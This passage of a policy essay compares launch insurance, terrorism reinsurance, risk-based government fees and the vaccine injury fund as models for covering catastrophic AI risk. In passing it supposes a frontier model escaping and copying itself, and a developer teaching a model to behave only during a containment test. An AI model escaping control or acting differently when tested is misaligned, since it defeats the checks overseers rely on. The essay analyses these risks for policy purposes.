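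Suppose the FAA requires a launch company to carry $100 million of insurance, and its rocket breaks up over a town and does $6 billion in damage. Insurers would pay the first $100 million, Congress could vote to pay roughly the next $4 billion, and the company would owe the rest, about $1.9 billion. The company may buy insurance for that last part, but federal law does not require it to, as Cackley explained in GAO testimony to Congress.

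The required insurance can also be less than the FAA's estimate, because the law never requires more cover than the world market sells at a reasonable cost. *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries*, which looks at launch insurance as a possible model for AI, found no clear definition of "reasonable", although the FAA has cited NASA's practice of comparing the price of the insurance with the price of the launch.

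People in the industry call the second layer indemnification. Ground Based Space Matters' *U.S. Space Launch and Reentry “Indemnification”* (2018) objects to the word, because Congress would still have to decide whether to provide any money. Under the U.S. Code's *Paying claims exceeding liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements*, the president has 90 days to send Congress a compensation plan once a court decision indicates that claims may exceed the insurance. If the plan needs new money, the Senate must consider it within 60 days of session and may debate it for at most ten hours, but it can still vote no. The government also cannot pay for harm that results from the company's willful misconduct.

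This layer is temporary, but Congress has repeatedly extended it. It now applies to licenses for which the government receives a complete application by September 30, 2028, according to PolicyRisk. SpaceNews reported that the latest extension, the ninth since 1999, was part of the annual defense bill.

The government layer appears never to have paid out. As of 2012, no outsider's claim had exceeded a launch company's insurance (Occupational Health & Safety, *Commercial Space Launch Indemnification Outdated*, 2012). The GAO later found that 50 of 433 launches between 2000 and January 2023, about 12%, ended in explosions or other failures, but none killed or seriously injured a member of the public or significantly damaged the public's property (reposted in New Space Economy, *Commercial Space Transportation*, 2025). When a Starship launch broke windows and damaged cars in Port Isabel, Texas,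 the law firm Taft expected SpaceX's required insurance to pay (*SpaceX's Starship Explosion Shows the Need for Robust Commercial Space Insurance*).

This is good evidence that keeping people away from rockets works, but almost no evidence about whether Congress would pay quickly, or at all, if a launch destroyed part of a city.

### How the FAA calculates maximum probable loss

Maximum probable loss is the largest loss that officials can reasonably expect from a launch, and the rules define "reasonably" by probability. For harm to outsiders, the FAA sets the figure so that claims from one launch have a 1-in-10-million chance of exceeding it. For government property, it uses a chance of 1 in 100,000.

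The FAA (2021) described the method in a report to Congress. The agency's software simulates thousands of accidents, each with its own time, type of failure and probability. For each accident, a physics model predicts where the fragments land and how many people they kill or seriously injure. The software then adds up the probabilities to find the chance of at least one casualty, at least two, and so on.

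If the chance of more than 30 casualties were 1 in 10 million, the FAA would count 30 casualties at $3 million each, or $90 million, and calculate damage to buildings in a similar way. The average number of casualties would not be useful here, because a launch can have a very low average and still carry a small chance of disaster.

The required amounts are usually modest. They averaged about $99 million in 2012, and an industry committee wrote in the FAA's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility Aerospace Rulemaking Committee* (2024) that they are still often around $100 million. Zafar reports in *SpaceX Gets FAA Starship Flight 9 Approval* that the FAA required the statutory maximum of $500 million for Starship's ninth flight.

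Even in space launch, people disagree about the inputs used to set insurance requirements. The figure of $3 million per casualty dates from 1988, and researchers hired by the FAA suggested roughly doubling it. The industry committee wanted to keep that figure and loosen the threshold for outsiders from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million. The looser threshold would lower the insurance that companies must buy and expose the government to more likely accidents. The committee also complained that the FAA had refused it full access to reports on the software. In a 2018 review, GAO faulted the FAA for leaving out what its new method would cost companies in premiums and the government in possible payouts.

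At the current threshold, if a company insures its entire maximum probable loss, there is at most a 1-in-10-million chance that the government will pay up to $4 billion, so the government's expected cost is no more than $400 per launch. The expected cost could be higher for Starship, because its maximum probable loss may exceed $500 million, the most insurance the law lets the FAA require.

### Who gives up the right to sue

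The companies taking part in a launch must also sign cross-waivers, in which each gives up its claims against the others. If a rocket explodes with a $300 million satellite on board, the satellite's owner bears that loss, even if the rocket company was careless. The rocket company can't sue the firm that made a faulty valve. Each company also takes responsibility for injuries to its own employees. The waivers don't cover willful misconduct, and outsiders can still sue anyone involved.

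As in nuclear power, one policy covers everyone involved, here including the government, against those outside claims. The waivers would be harder for AI developers to copy. A launch has a limited number of participants, who can sign contracts beforehand, but a frontier model may have millions of users. If every deployer signed a waiver, a hospital that bought an AI agent could not recover any damages from the developer if the agent wiped the hospital's records.

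### Why the government would owe money anyway

The US government had a reason to require launch insurance that has no equivalent in AI. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a launching state is absolutely liable for damage its space objects cause on the ground or to aircraft in flight, meaning it must pay even if nobody was careless. A country counts as a launching state if the launch happens from its territory, so if a private American rocket launched from the US fell on a town in Brazil, Brazil could claim compensation from the US government. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025) lists such treaty duties among the reasons for the 1988 law. The required insurance therefore protects taxpayers as well as victims.

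The best-known claim under the convention followed the crash of Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a small nuclear reactor, which scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in January 1978. Canada asked the Soviet Union for about C$6 million toward the search and cleanup. Although Canada knew whose satellite it was and did not have to prove fault, the claim was not settled until 1981, when the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without admitting liability.

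The problem may return as companies prepare to launch their own nuclear systems. *U.S. Commercial Launches of Space Nuclear Systems* (Tolliver, Fowler and Merrifield, 2025) discusses the insurance problems that the risk of contamination would create.

No similar treaty makes a government pay for harm that a private company's AI model causes abroad. Congress could offer AI developers a backstop, meaning government cover for losses above what private parties must pay, but this would create a new liability for the government.

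### The terrorism program, which reinsures the insurers

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover so suddenly that, according to Trout and colleagues, construction froze and aircraft stayed on the ground. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the government reinsures insurers by paying part of their claims after an attack. In return, insurers must offer terrorism cover to their commercial customers.

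Federal money becomes available only after the Treasury secretary certifies an attack as terrorism, and only if insured losses from certified attacks exceed $200 million in a year. Each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the lines of business the law covers, and the government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above that. An insurer with $5 billion in those premiums and $10 billion in claims would pay the first $1 billion and a fifth of the remaining $9 billion, or $2.8 billion in total. The government would pay the other $7.2 billion. Once losses reach $100 billion in a year, neither the government nor any insurer that has paid its deductible owes more.

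Insurers pay the government nothing in advance for this cover. The Treasury can recover its money later through a surcharge on commercial policies nationwide. If the industry's own payments fall below a set amount, the Treasury must recover part of what it spent, with a 40% markup. Congress passed the Act as a temporary measure and has renewed it four times, most recently in 2019, when it extended the Act to the end of 2027.

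The surcharge would fall on shopkeepers and landlords who had nothing to do with the attack. That is defensible for terrorism, since nobody can charge the terrorists and most policyholders can do little to stop them. It would be much harder to defend for AI, because the developer decides how tightly to contain a model during testing but would pay almost nothing under a surcharge spread across every business in the country.

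### The case for an AI backstop

People who want a federal backstop for AI mostly worry about what will happen to other businesses when insurers stop covering AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. It argues that most businesses effectively can't do what they can't insure. A clinic that would gain from an AI scheduling agent might not use one if a single mistake could void its cover.

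Insurers have good reason to hold back, because the losses might all come at once. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. A fault in one model could bring claims from thousands of policyholders on the same day, and an insurer can't offset those claims with premiums from unaffected customers. A government can borrow and spread the cost over all taxpayers for decades. CSIS points out that private insurers were willing to cover nuclear accidents and terrorism only after governments agreed to take the worst losses.

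Another argument for government cover is practical and doesn't depend on the insurance market. After a $500 billion disaster, a government would be under enormous pressure to pay the victims, even if the law didn't require it. If it expects to pay anyway, it would do better to set the terms beforehand, while it can still ask developers for something in return.

CSIS would ask the industry to put in its own money first. It wants Congress to prepare a backstop but wait to activate it until Congress can tell from a national database of AI incidents what needs covering. The layers would resemble those of the early nuclear system. Citing figures from Trout and colleagues, CSIS describes about $500 million of private cover, then an industry pool in the low tens of billions, with government cover above both. It prefers this to the design used for terrorism insurance, which Trout and colleagues criticize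 as a subsidy in practice.

Congress would also have to define in advance which model failures count, how large the losses must be and who certifies them. CSIS cites the drug company Merck as an example of the danger of vague wording. Merck fought its insurers for years over whether a policy exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion in losses from a 2017 cyberattack.

Separately, CSIS wants governments to license independent organizations to verify the safety of AI systems. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed that idea, sponsored the research.

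CSIS adds that if private insurers can handle AI, the backstop would never trigger and "would cost nothing". But the promise could be very expensive even if the federal accounts showed no cost in most years. If an accident has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, the government would expect to pay nothing in 999 years out of 1,000, while a private insurer would charge for the same cover every year.

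*Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes a three-tier scheme that would require more of developers. They would have to buy private liability insurance and would share recurring, smaller losses through an industry pool. The government would reinsure rare, catastrophic losses. To stay eligible for cover, developers would have to meet safety criteria that could change with the technology. The paper presents this as an alternative to licensing. The nuclear industry's pool, by contrast, pays only after a severe accident. Under this proposal, taxpayers would be responsible for the most severe AI accidents, which developers have the weakest reason to prevent.

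Henson's *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* also starts from the nuclear system but focuses more on hospitals and self-driving cars. It argues that AI damage is too varied and unpredictable for ordinary insurance pricing, and proposes government-backed cover with its own pricing model and oversight. The main aim is to compensate victims while the technology develops. Charging for the cover would be better than providing free reinsurance, provided the price fell when a developer took more care.

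### Whether anyone could calculate the figure for an AI model

A backstop built like the launch system would need an estimate of the maximum probable loss for each model. According to CSIS, a 2025 Geneva Association assessment found that generative AI fails three of the nine standard tests of insurability outright, including the test for maximum possible loss.

The FAA's task is difficult but has clear limits. Engineers know how much fuel a rocket carries and how fast it is going, and population data show who lives below. Rockets also fail often enough to give the FAA a useful record. The danger from a launch soon passes, so the company's insurance can end about 30 days after an orbital launch.

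A frontier model has no comparable limits. A model that escapes can copy itself to new computers, so the damage might keep growing after the developer shuts down the original, and could also depend on what criminals do with the copies. Nobody has a complete list of the ways such a model could fail, and Trout and colleagues include formal AI catastrophe scenarios among the tools that insurers and risk modelers still have to build. They also report that the length of task AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so a figure calculated in January could be badly out of date by December.

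Unlike rocket engineers, developers can run a test millions of times. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in 10 million runs, a developer would need about 30 million runs without a failure. That might be affordable for a short task. But the result would apply only to situations like the ones tested, and only if the model behaved the same way outside the test.

The calculation looks much more practical for systems with narrow powers, which are also the systems that least need a government backstop. If an agent can move no more than $10,000 from each of 50,000 bank accounts, it can't directly lose more than $500 million. An official could make a similar estimate for a delivery robot from its weight and speed.

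Suppose officials somehow knew the exact odds in the running example. The developer's accident has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year, which is 10,000 times the FAA's threshold for a single launch, so the maximum probable loss would be the full $500 billion. The $100 million precaution would not lower that figure, because it would only reduce the odds to 1 in 2,000, still far above the threshold.

The launch rules would not make the developer insure all of that, because they never require more than $500 million of cover for outsiders' claims, or more than the market sells at a reasonable cost. CSIS reports that OpenAI's insurance covers at most about $300 million. Government cover for rockets is usually reserved for extremely rare accidents, but for AI it would begin at $500 million or less, however likely the accident was.

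### The example with free cover above $20 billion

Suppose the government promises to pay all damage above $20 billion and charges nothing for the promise. After the $500 billion accident, the developer would pay $20 billion and taxpayers would pay $480 billion.

The precaution would now save the developer an average of $10 million a year ($20 billion × 1/2,000) but still cost $100 million. The developer refuses it, as it did under plain strict liability, and the gap between cost and savings is now wider. Taxpayers would save $240 million a year if the developer took the precaution.

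| Arrangement | Developer's yearly saving from the precaution | Taxpayers' expected yearly cost without it | Paid to victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, no cover | $25 million | $0 | $50 billion |
| Launch rules, with $500 million of insurance and $4 billion from Congress | About $25 million | $4 million | $54.5 billion |
| Free cover above $20 billion | $10 million | $480 million | $500 billion |
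| The same cover, with $50 billion recovered later from five developers equally | $15 million | $430 million | $500 billion |

A close copy of the launch rules would barely change the developer's incentive, because the developer would again be liable for losses above the government's layer, and these would still take everything it owned. Such a copy would also do very little for the victims. The open-ended promise pays victims in full, but it weakens the developer's incentive by limiting its loss to less than half of its assets. Recovering some of the money afterward restores only part of that incentive, because rivals pay four-fifths of what is recovered.

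Most of the free cover's value goes to the victims. Without it they would receive $50 billion, so the cover is worth an average of $450 million a year to them. The developer gains only $30 million a year, because bankruptcy would have limited what it had to pay anyway. The cover would still encourage the developer to run riskier models, since it would run any model that earned more than $20 million a year, down from $50 million under plain strict liability.

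The government could offer the cover only to developers that took the precaution. But if joining were voluntary, this developer would decline. If it joined, it would pay $100 million for the precaution and expect to pay another $10 million a year in damages. If it stayed out and skipped the precaution, it would expect to pay $50 million. It would join only if the precaution cost $40 million or less.

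Safety conditions would therefore have to be compulsory, as the FAA's are. A launch company can't skip the safety review by declining federal cover, because it needs the license to fly. If the law required every frontier developer to take the precaution, the backstop would cost taxpayers an average of $240 million a year, and the victims of any accident that still happened would receive the full $500 billion. But developers would still have little financial reason to look for a better precaution than the one the government chose.

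## A government fee set by each developer's risk

A government that expects to pay for AI disasters could charge developers for the risk in advance, as an insurer would. If the charge fell whenever a developer made its models safer, developers would have a reason to look for precautions that no official had thought of. Economists call a charge equal to the harm an activity does to outsiders a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who made the case for such taxes in 1920. Carbon taxes are an example. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) counts catastrophic risk among the harms that AI companies impose on others without paying for them, but calls its probability and expected cost "inherently speculative".

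### A fee for each training run

Trout proposed the most detailed version in 2024, as an alternative to Weil's punitive damages. He would require every developer to pay the government a fee each time it trains a model above a threshold of "effective compute", the number of computing operations multiplied by a factor for algorithmic efficiency. In return, the government would indemnify the developer against liability for disasters too large to insure. Trout prefers this to reinsuring insurers, as the terrorism program does, because the government can then directly charge the company that creates the risk.

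An agency such as the Department of Homeland Security would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the probabilities in a regular survey, perhaps yearly, and the fee scale would stay fixed until the next survey. A developer that skipped the last survey could not train a frontier model.

The government also charged reactor owners for its old nuclear indemnity, but Trout points out that the fee was a plant's maximum power output multiplied by a fixed number. An owner could reduce the fee only by designing a smaller plant, not by training the operators better or replacing a doubtful valve.

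A fee for AI could easily have the same problem. In Trout's sample survey question, respondents estimate how likely an AI trained with a given amount of compute is to cause a disaster within a given time. Under a fee scale based on their answers, two developers would pay the same for equally large training runs, even if one tested its models on isolated machines and the other left them connected to the internet. Trout also mentions individualized fees, which would need separate questions about each developer's practices.

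### The example under a risk-based fee

Suppose the $50 billion developer trains one covered model a year, and the government promises to pay for the whole $500 billion accident. If the chance of that accident is 1 in 1,000 each year, a fee equal to the expected loss is $500 million a year. The $100 million precaution halves the chance and so cuts the fee by $250 million. The developer therefore adopts it and saves $150 million overall.

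The fee also corrects the developer's decision about whether to run the model. With the precaution in place, the model is worth running only if it earns more than $350 million a year, and that threshold is the same for the developer and for society. The developer also saves money by limiting the damage an accident would cause. An emergency shutdown system that reduced the damage from $500 billion to $100 billion would cut the original fee by $400 million a year, whereas the developer would gain nothing from the system under plain strict liability.

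Managers who don't believe in the danger would still respond to the fee, as they would to compulsory insurance. If they put the chance of a catastrophe at only 1 in 100,000, the precaution would be worth just $2.5 million a year to them under strict liability, even if their company could pay the full $500 billion. With the fee, they would pay an extra $250 million for going without it.

All this depends on a fee that tracks the individual developer's risk reasonably well:

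| How the government sets the fee | Fee without the precaution | Fee with the precaution | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer's true expected loss | $500 million | $250 million | $250 million |
| A fixed multiple of compute | $500 million | $500 million | $0 |
| One scale for five similar developers, based on their average risk | $500 million | $450 million | $50 million |
| Each developer's expected loss, with the risk put ten times too low | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million |

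Only the first arrangement gets the developer to spend the $100 million. A fee on compute alone gives the developer a reason to train a smaller model but not to contain it better. The compute fee does worse than plain strict liability, which offered the developer a saving of $25 million, because the government now covers the developer's share of the loss.

On a common scale, as in an equal pool, most of the benefit of one developer's precaution goes to its rivals.

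The estimates don't have to be very accurate, though. The developer would still buy the precaution if the survey's estimate of the risk were 1 in 2,500 instead of 1 in 1,000, because the saving would then be exactly $100 million.

### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Developers probably know the most about their own models, but they would pay a higher fee if they admitted to a high risk. Trout proposes addressing this with a survey method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Dražen Prelec of MIT published in 2004 in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data*. It pays people according to how their answers compare with everyone else's, so it doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

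Each respondent picks one answer from a list and also predicts what share of the respondents will pick each answer. The method works only with a fixed list of answers, as *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes, so a survey about risk would have to offer bands such as "about 1 in 1,000". A respondent who picks answer k then receives this score:

log(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α × Σⱼ x̄ⱼ log(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

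x̄ₖ is the share of people who picked answer k, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for it, an average that low predictions pull down strongly. The first term, the information score, is positive when an answer is more common than people predicted. The second term scores the respondent's own predictions, yⱼ, over all the answers. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. The survey's organizers choose α, the weight on predictions.

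Suppose 100 experts estimate the yearly chance of the $500 billion accident. Sixty pick "about 1 in 1,000" and predict an even split. The other 40 pick "about 1 in 10,000" and predict that only a third of the experts will choose the higher figure. With natural logarithms and α set to 1, they score as follows:

| | Picked 1 in 1,000 | Picked 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Share who picked it | 60% | 40% |
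| Geometric mean of the predictions for it | 42.5% | 56.1% |
| Information score | +0.34 | −0.34 |
| Prediction score | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| Total | +0.32 | −0.49 |

The higher figure wins because it was surprisingly common, whether or not it is right. A respondent can't know beforehand which answer will be surprisingly common, but she can make a guess from her own opinion. If she found the evidence convincing, others probably did too, so she should expect her view to be more common than people who disagree with her will predict.

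The numbers above come from a case in which this reasoning holds exactly. Everyone knows at the start that the evidence will persuade either 60% or 20% of experts of the higher figure, and that both are equally likely. If the others answer honestly, an expert who believes the higher figure expects an information score of 0.11 for reporting it and −0.19 for reporting the lower one. An expert who believes the lower figure expects 0.05 for reporting it and −0.28 for reporting the higher one. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium: nobody gains by lying if the others tell the truth.

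#### Collusion and common knowledge

The scores don't show what happens if the other experts lie too. If all 100 experts swapped the two answers and adjusted their predictions to match, each would earn exactly the same as before, because the formula uses only counts. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* notes that such dishonest equilibria can pay at least as much as honesty.

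Experts can even earn more by colluding. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses the score to train language models, describes a group that scored highly because its answers converged on one option while its predictions stayed spread out. If all 100 experts picked "1 in 10,000" but left their predictions unchanged, each would earn an information score of 0.58. The prediction scores would cancel the group's gain only if α were 1. A fee based on the experts' average answer would fall from $320 million to $50 million. Trout would fine collusion heavily and pay whistleblowers modest rewards.

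The method also weakens when people already know what the others think. If all 100 experts knew that 60 of them believed the higher figure, and predicted accordingly, both information scores would be zero and honesty would earn nothing extra. Trout would therefore bar participants from running their own surveys shortly before the official one. But they could still learn each other's views from public sources. Trout's opening paragraph cites a published survey of thousands of AI researchers, and experts in this field readily announce their estimates.

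#### What field tests found

Ray Weaver and Prelec tested the method in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (2013). They asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognized, including some that didn't exist. People paid by their scores claimed to recognize fewer of the fakes, even when they also earned money for exaggerating. The method also worked better than a solemn oath to tell the truth. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) calls this result promising for surveys about what people would pay for public goods. MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* page lists projects on chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasts.

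These results are encouraging, but they come from ordinary survey respondents, none of whom faced a $500 million fee. Trout himself says the method needs more tests.

### When developers gain by understating the risk

If the fee depended on the average of 100 answers, a developer that switched its own answer from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 would save $4.5 million. In the invented survey, it would expect to lose 0.30 points by switching. To make honesty worthwhile, the government would have to set the stakes at about $15 million a point, and the 40 experts on the losing side would each owe roughly $7 million. No academic would agree to that, so the high stakes would have to apply only to developers.

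Trout's simpler remedy is to ignore each developer's own answers when calculating its fee. Those answers would then affect only its rivals' fees, so the developer would gain nothing by joining them in a lie. He would also survey far more independent experts than developers. In a survey of 100 people, five lying developers could cut the fee by only $22.5 million.

Both protections discard some of the information the survey was meant to collect. Suppose the developer in the example invents a better containment system. Its engineers know how well the system works, but their answers no longer count toward the developer's fee, and the outside experts know only what the company has told them. Trout likes that developers could report what their secrets imply about risk without revealing the secrets, but that helps much less if the fee depends on convincing outsiders. A developer might also exaggerate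 its rivals' risks to raise their fees.

### Paying for safety research

Trout would use some of the fees to pay for the safety research that developers underfund. Developers and research institutions would propose projects, developers would contribute to the ones they found useful, and the government would top up the contributions using quadratic financing. This formula sets a project's total funding by adding the square roots of the contributions and squaring the sum. If five developers each gave $1 million to a project, it would receive $25 million, $20 million of it from the government. If one developer gave $5 million alone, the government would add nothing.

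The formula directs public money to research that many developers want, without an official having to choose. It also encourages fraud, because a developer that posed as five contributors would turn its $5 million into $25 million.

The scarce resource may be chips instead of money. In an illustrative scenario in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), shifting computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. When the starting probability was 25%, it fell to 14%.

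### Objections to charging for risk in advance

A wrong estimate could go unnoticed for generations. The chance of 50 years passing without an accident is 95% if the annual risk is 1 in 1,000, and 99.5% if it is 1 in 10,000. Fifty years without an accident would therefore be very weak evidence about which figure was right.

Trout can reply that the Truth Serum exists for questions like this, and that a survey draws on more private knowledge than a jury or a government agency could. Markets might supply a second estimate if catastrophe bonds ever trade widely. But the Truth Serum rewards honest answers even when they are wrong. If every expert sincerely made the same mistake, they would all be paid and the fee would be wrong.

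The fee also cannot help victims if nobody is left to compensate. Trout concedes that a government, like a company, cannot pay for an existential disaster, but argues that the fee would make such a disaster less likely. After a smaller catastrophe, the government would pay the indemnity, mostly from taxes or borrowing. The developer's fees of $500 million a year would take 1,000 years to add up to $500 billion, even if the government saved all of the money and spent none on research.

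Pricing the risk of extinction would produce very large fees, even at tiny probabilities. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses a value of about $10 million per life, meaning a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. At that value, the fee for a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of killing all 340 million or so Americans would be $3.4 trillion a year. No developer could pay it, so the fee would amount to a ban. Even a 1-in-7-million chance would justify roughly the $500 million fee in the example, so small disagreements about tiny probabilities could decide whether a company survives.

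#### Private beliefs and testing

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that any ordinary tax can get developers to test enough. In their model, a developer can release an algorithm to a few users, learn about its harms, and then decide whether to sell it to everyone. Developers are more optimistic than the regulator, who can't tell how optimistic each one is. A tax on past harm fails because optimists don't expect to owe much. A tax on expected harm would have to charge optimists more, since they also expect too much good news from testing. Every developer would then pretend to be a pessimist, whereas Trout worries that developers would pretend to be optimists.

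They propose that the regulator limit the first release to a set number of users, then approve or withdraw the product after seeing the results. This works in their model because harm rises in proportion to the number of users, so a small trial is fairly safe. It would work less well for the accident in the running example, since an AI model that escapes during testing could do $500 billion in damage before it has any customers.

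Their analysis still favors a fee over damages when a firm can't pay for all the harm it does. If the developer and the regulator agree about the risk, a tax on expected harm leads to the right final decision on release, though not the right amount of testing, while a tax on actual harm leads to neither. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, found that liability outperforms restrictions set beforehand in many scenarios, but it can do so only if the injurer has the money.

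#### The race between developers

A fee equal to expected harm would also leave developers racing for the same commercial prize. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three competing labs that each ignore part of the danger their speed creates and gain by finishing first. In the paper's illustrative figures, the labs take 18 months to get through the most dangerous stage of development, compared with 69 months under a common rule.

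A fee could correct the first problem by making each lab account for the danger to all three. Gan's figures imply that this alone would close 60% to 70% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule if racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and about 80% if that chance is 25%. His common rule is based only on the labs' own losses, so a fee that also charged for harm to everyone else could slow them further.

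### Other taxes on AI companies

Most AI taxes proposed in 2025 and 2026 are unrelated to disasters. Faivre and Cen describe a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would impose a one-time tax, based on stock, to start a public wealth fund. They also describe a tax on data centers' electricity use that Virginia lawmakers approved. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested taxing AI companies to pay for a universal basic income, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026). Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a surcharge on the use of AI models, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), to protect government revenue as machines replace workers.

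Some proposals would tax computing power. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) mentions a charge on the number of operations each company uses, intended to make AI more efficient. Gan notes that Jones has asked whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. Such a tax might slow development and pay for useful work, but like the old nuclear fee, it would not reward the developer in the example for containing its model.

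Taxes have a practical advantage in the United States because Congress can pass them with a simple majority under its budget rules. But tax authorities need something they can measure, which is probably why these proposals base the tax on electricity, tokens, chips or profits. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing the unusually high profits of companies that build the largest models, but they admit that this would not put a price on any particular danger.

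Their idea of lowering taxes for developers whose models do well on safety tests comes closer to a risk-based fee, though they warn that companies might satisfy the test without reducing the danger. If passing a containment test halved the developer's $500 million fee, it would save $250 million, which would justify spending $100 million on real containment. But the developer would keep more of that saving if it could pass by spending $10 million on teaching the model to behave during the test.

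## Compensation funds in place of lawsuits, as with vaccines

A levy can also pay for a fund that replaces lawsuits. The United States has run one for vaccines since 1988. When a child has a rare and serious reaction to a routine shot, the family files a claim against the government, which pays from a tax on every dose. The family doesn't have to show that anyone was careless, and federal law protects the manufacturer from most lawsuits. Government cover for rocket launches, by contrast, still lets injured outsiders sue.

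### From swine flu to the 1986 Act

Congress first addressed vaccine liability in 1976. Officials feared a swine flu pandemic and wanted to vaccinate the whole country, but insurers refused to cover the manufacturers. Congress therefore required anyone who blamed the vaccine for an injury to sue the United States, which could then try to recover the money from a negligent manufacturer. More than 40 million people got the shot in under three months. The pandemic never came, and officials stopped the campaign in December after some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. About 4,000 people filed claims, and taxpayers eventually paid roughly $90 million.

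A few years later, parents began to blame the DTP vaccine, which protects against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough), for seizures and brain damage. *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), by the health policy research group KFF, describes how sensational television programs increased the alarm, and how manufacturers with rising legal costs raised their prices or left the market.

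According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), families filed nine lawsuits against makers of the DTP vaccine between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers stopped making the vaccine. The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales.

By that estimate the vaccine business was judgment-proof, but the lawsuits drove companies out of the market instead of making them careless. The manufacturers belonged to large drug companies, which could lose the profits from their other products and so had good reason to drop one that earned little. Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which set up the fund.

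### How a claim works

The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP) covers a vaccine only after the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends it for routine use in children or pregnant women, Congress taxes it, and the health secretary adds it to an official list, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Compensation for COVID-19 Vaccine Injuries* (2025). The tax is 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents, according to Rizek's *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)* (2025), so a combined dose against measles, mumps and rubella is taxed $2.25.

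Suppose a woman's shoulder begins to hurt the day after a flu shot, and seven months later she still can't lift her arm. The Vaccine Injury Table lists shoulder injury for flu vaccine if the first symptom appears within 48 hours. Because she meets those terms, the law presumes that the vaccination caused her injury, and the government must pay unless it proves another cause. If her injury were not on the table, she would have to show that the vaccine more likely than not caused it. In a lawsuit, she would also have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault, according to the Congressional Research Service.

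A person injured by a vaccine has three years from her first symptom to file a petition with the U.S. Court of Federal Claims. The court assigns it to one of eight special masters, officers who act as judges in these cases. The health department is the opposing party, and its medical staff review her records and report whether they think she should be paid. The special master is supposed to decide within 240 days, not counting suspensions. Either side can appeal.

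An award covers medical costs, lost earnings, up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and a fixed $250,000 for a death. Congress has never raised either amount, though $250,000 in 1988 was worth roughly $700,000 in today's money. The program usually pays the petitioner's lawyer even if the claim fails, as long as it was reasonable to bring. Once the judgment is final, the petitioner has 90 days to accept the award or reject it and sue the manufacturer.

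#### What families can still sue over

Hannah Bruesewitz had a DTP shot in 1992, when she was six months old, and began having seizures within a day. A month before her parents filed their petition, the government removed her condition from the vaccine injury table, and the special master found that they had not proved the shot caused it. They rejected the judgment and sued Wyeth, which by then owned the vaccine's maker, Lederle, arguing that the company should have switched to a safer design.

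The Supreme Court ruled against the parents, 6–2. Under the 1986 Act, a manufacturer is not liable for a vaccine's side effects if they were "unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and the vaccine came with proper warnings. The parents argued that a side effect is avoidable if a safer design exists. The majority held that the Act bars every claim about a vaccine's design.

Families can still sue over a contaminated batch or an inadequate warning. But a company that has followed Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules usually defeats a claim about warnings, and it owes no punitive damages unless it committed fraud or a similar offence.

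### What the program has paid

By August 2026 people had filed more than 30,000 petitions. The program had compensated 13,310 of them, dismissed 13,360, and paid out about $5.6 billion, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the agency that runs it. Rizek gives the trust fund's balance as $4.7 billion at the end of November 2025. The fund earns more from interest than from the tax.

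KFF calculates that the program compensated 77% of the petitions it decided in the ten years to 2025, up from 28% in the ten years before. This is probably mainly because officials added shoulder injuries to the table in 2017 and because the earlier period included thousands of dismissed autism claims. An award doesn't mean that the vaccine caused the injury, since about 60% of awards come from settlements in which the health department has not accepted that it did.

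A typical petition to the vaccine program takes two to three years. That is several times the 240 days in the statute, but much faster than the Tesla Autopilot case, which took more than six years. Lawyers remain expensive even without an argument about fault. In the 2025 fiscal year they received about $64 million of the $207 million the program spent.

#### Fights over the table

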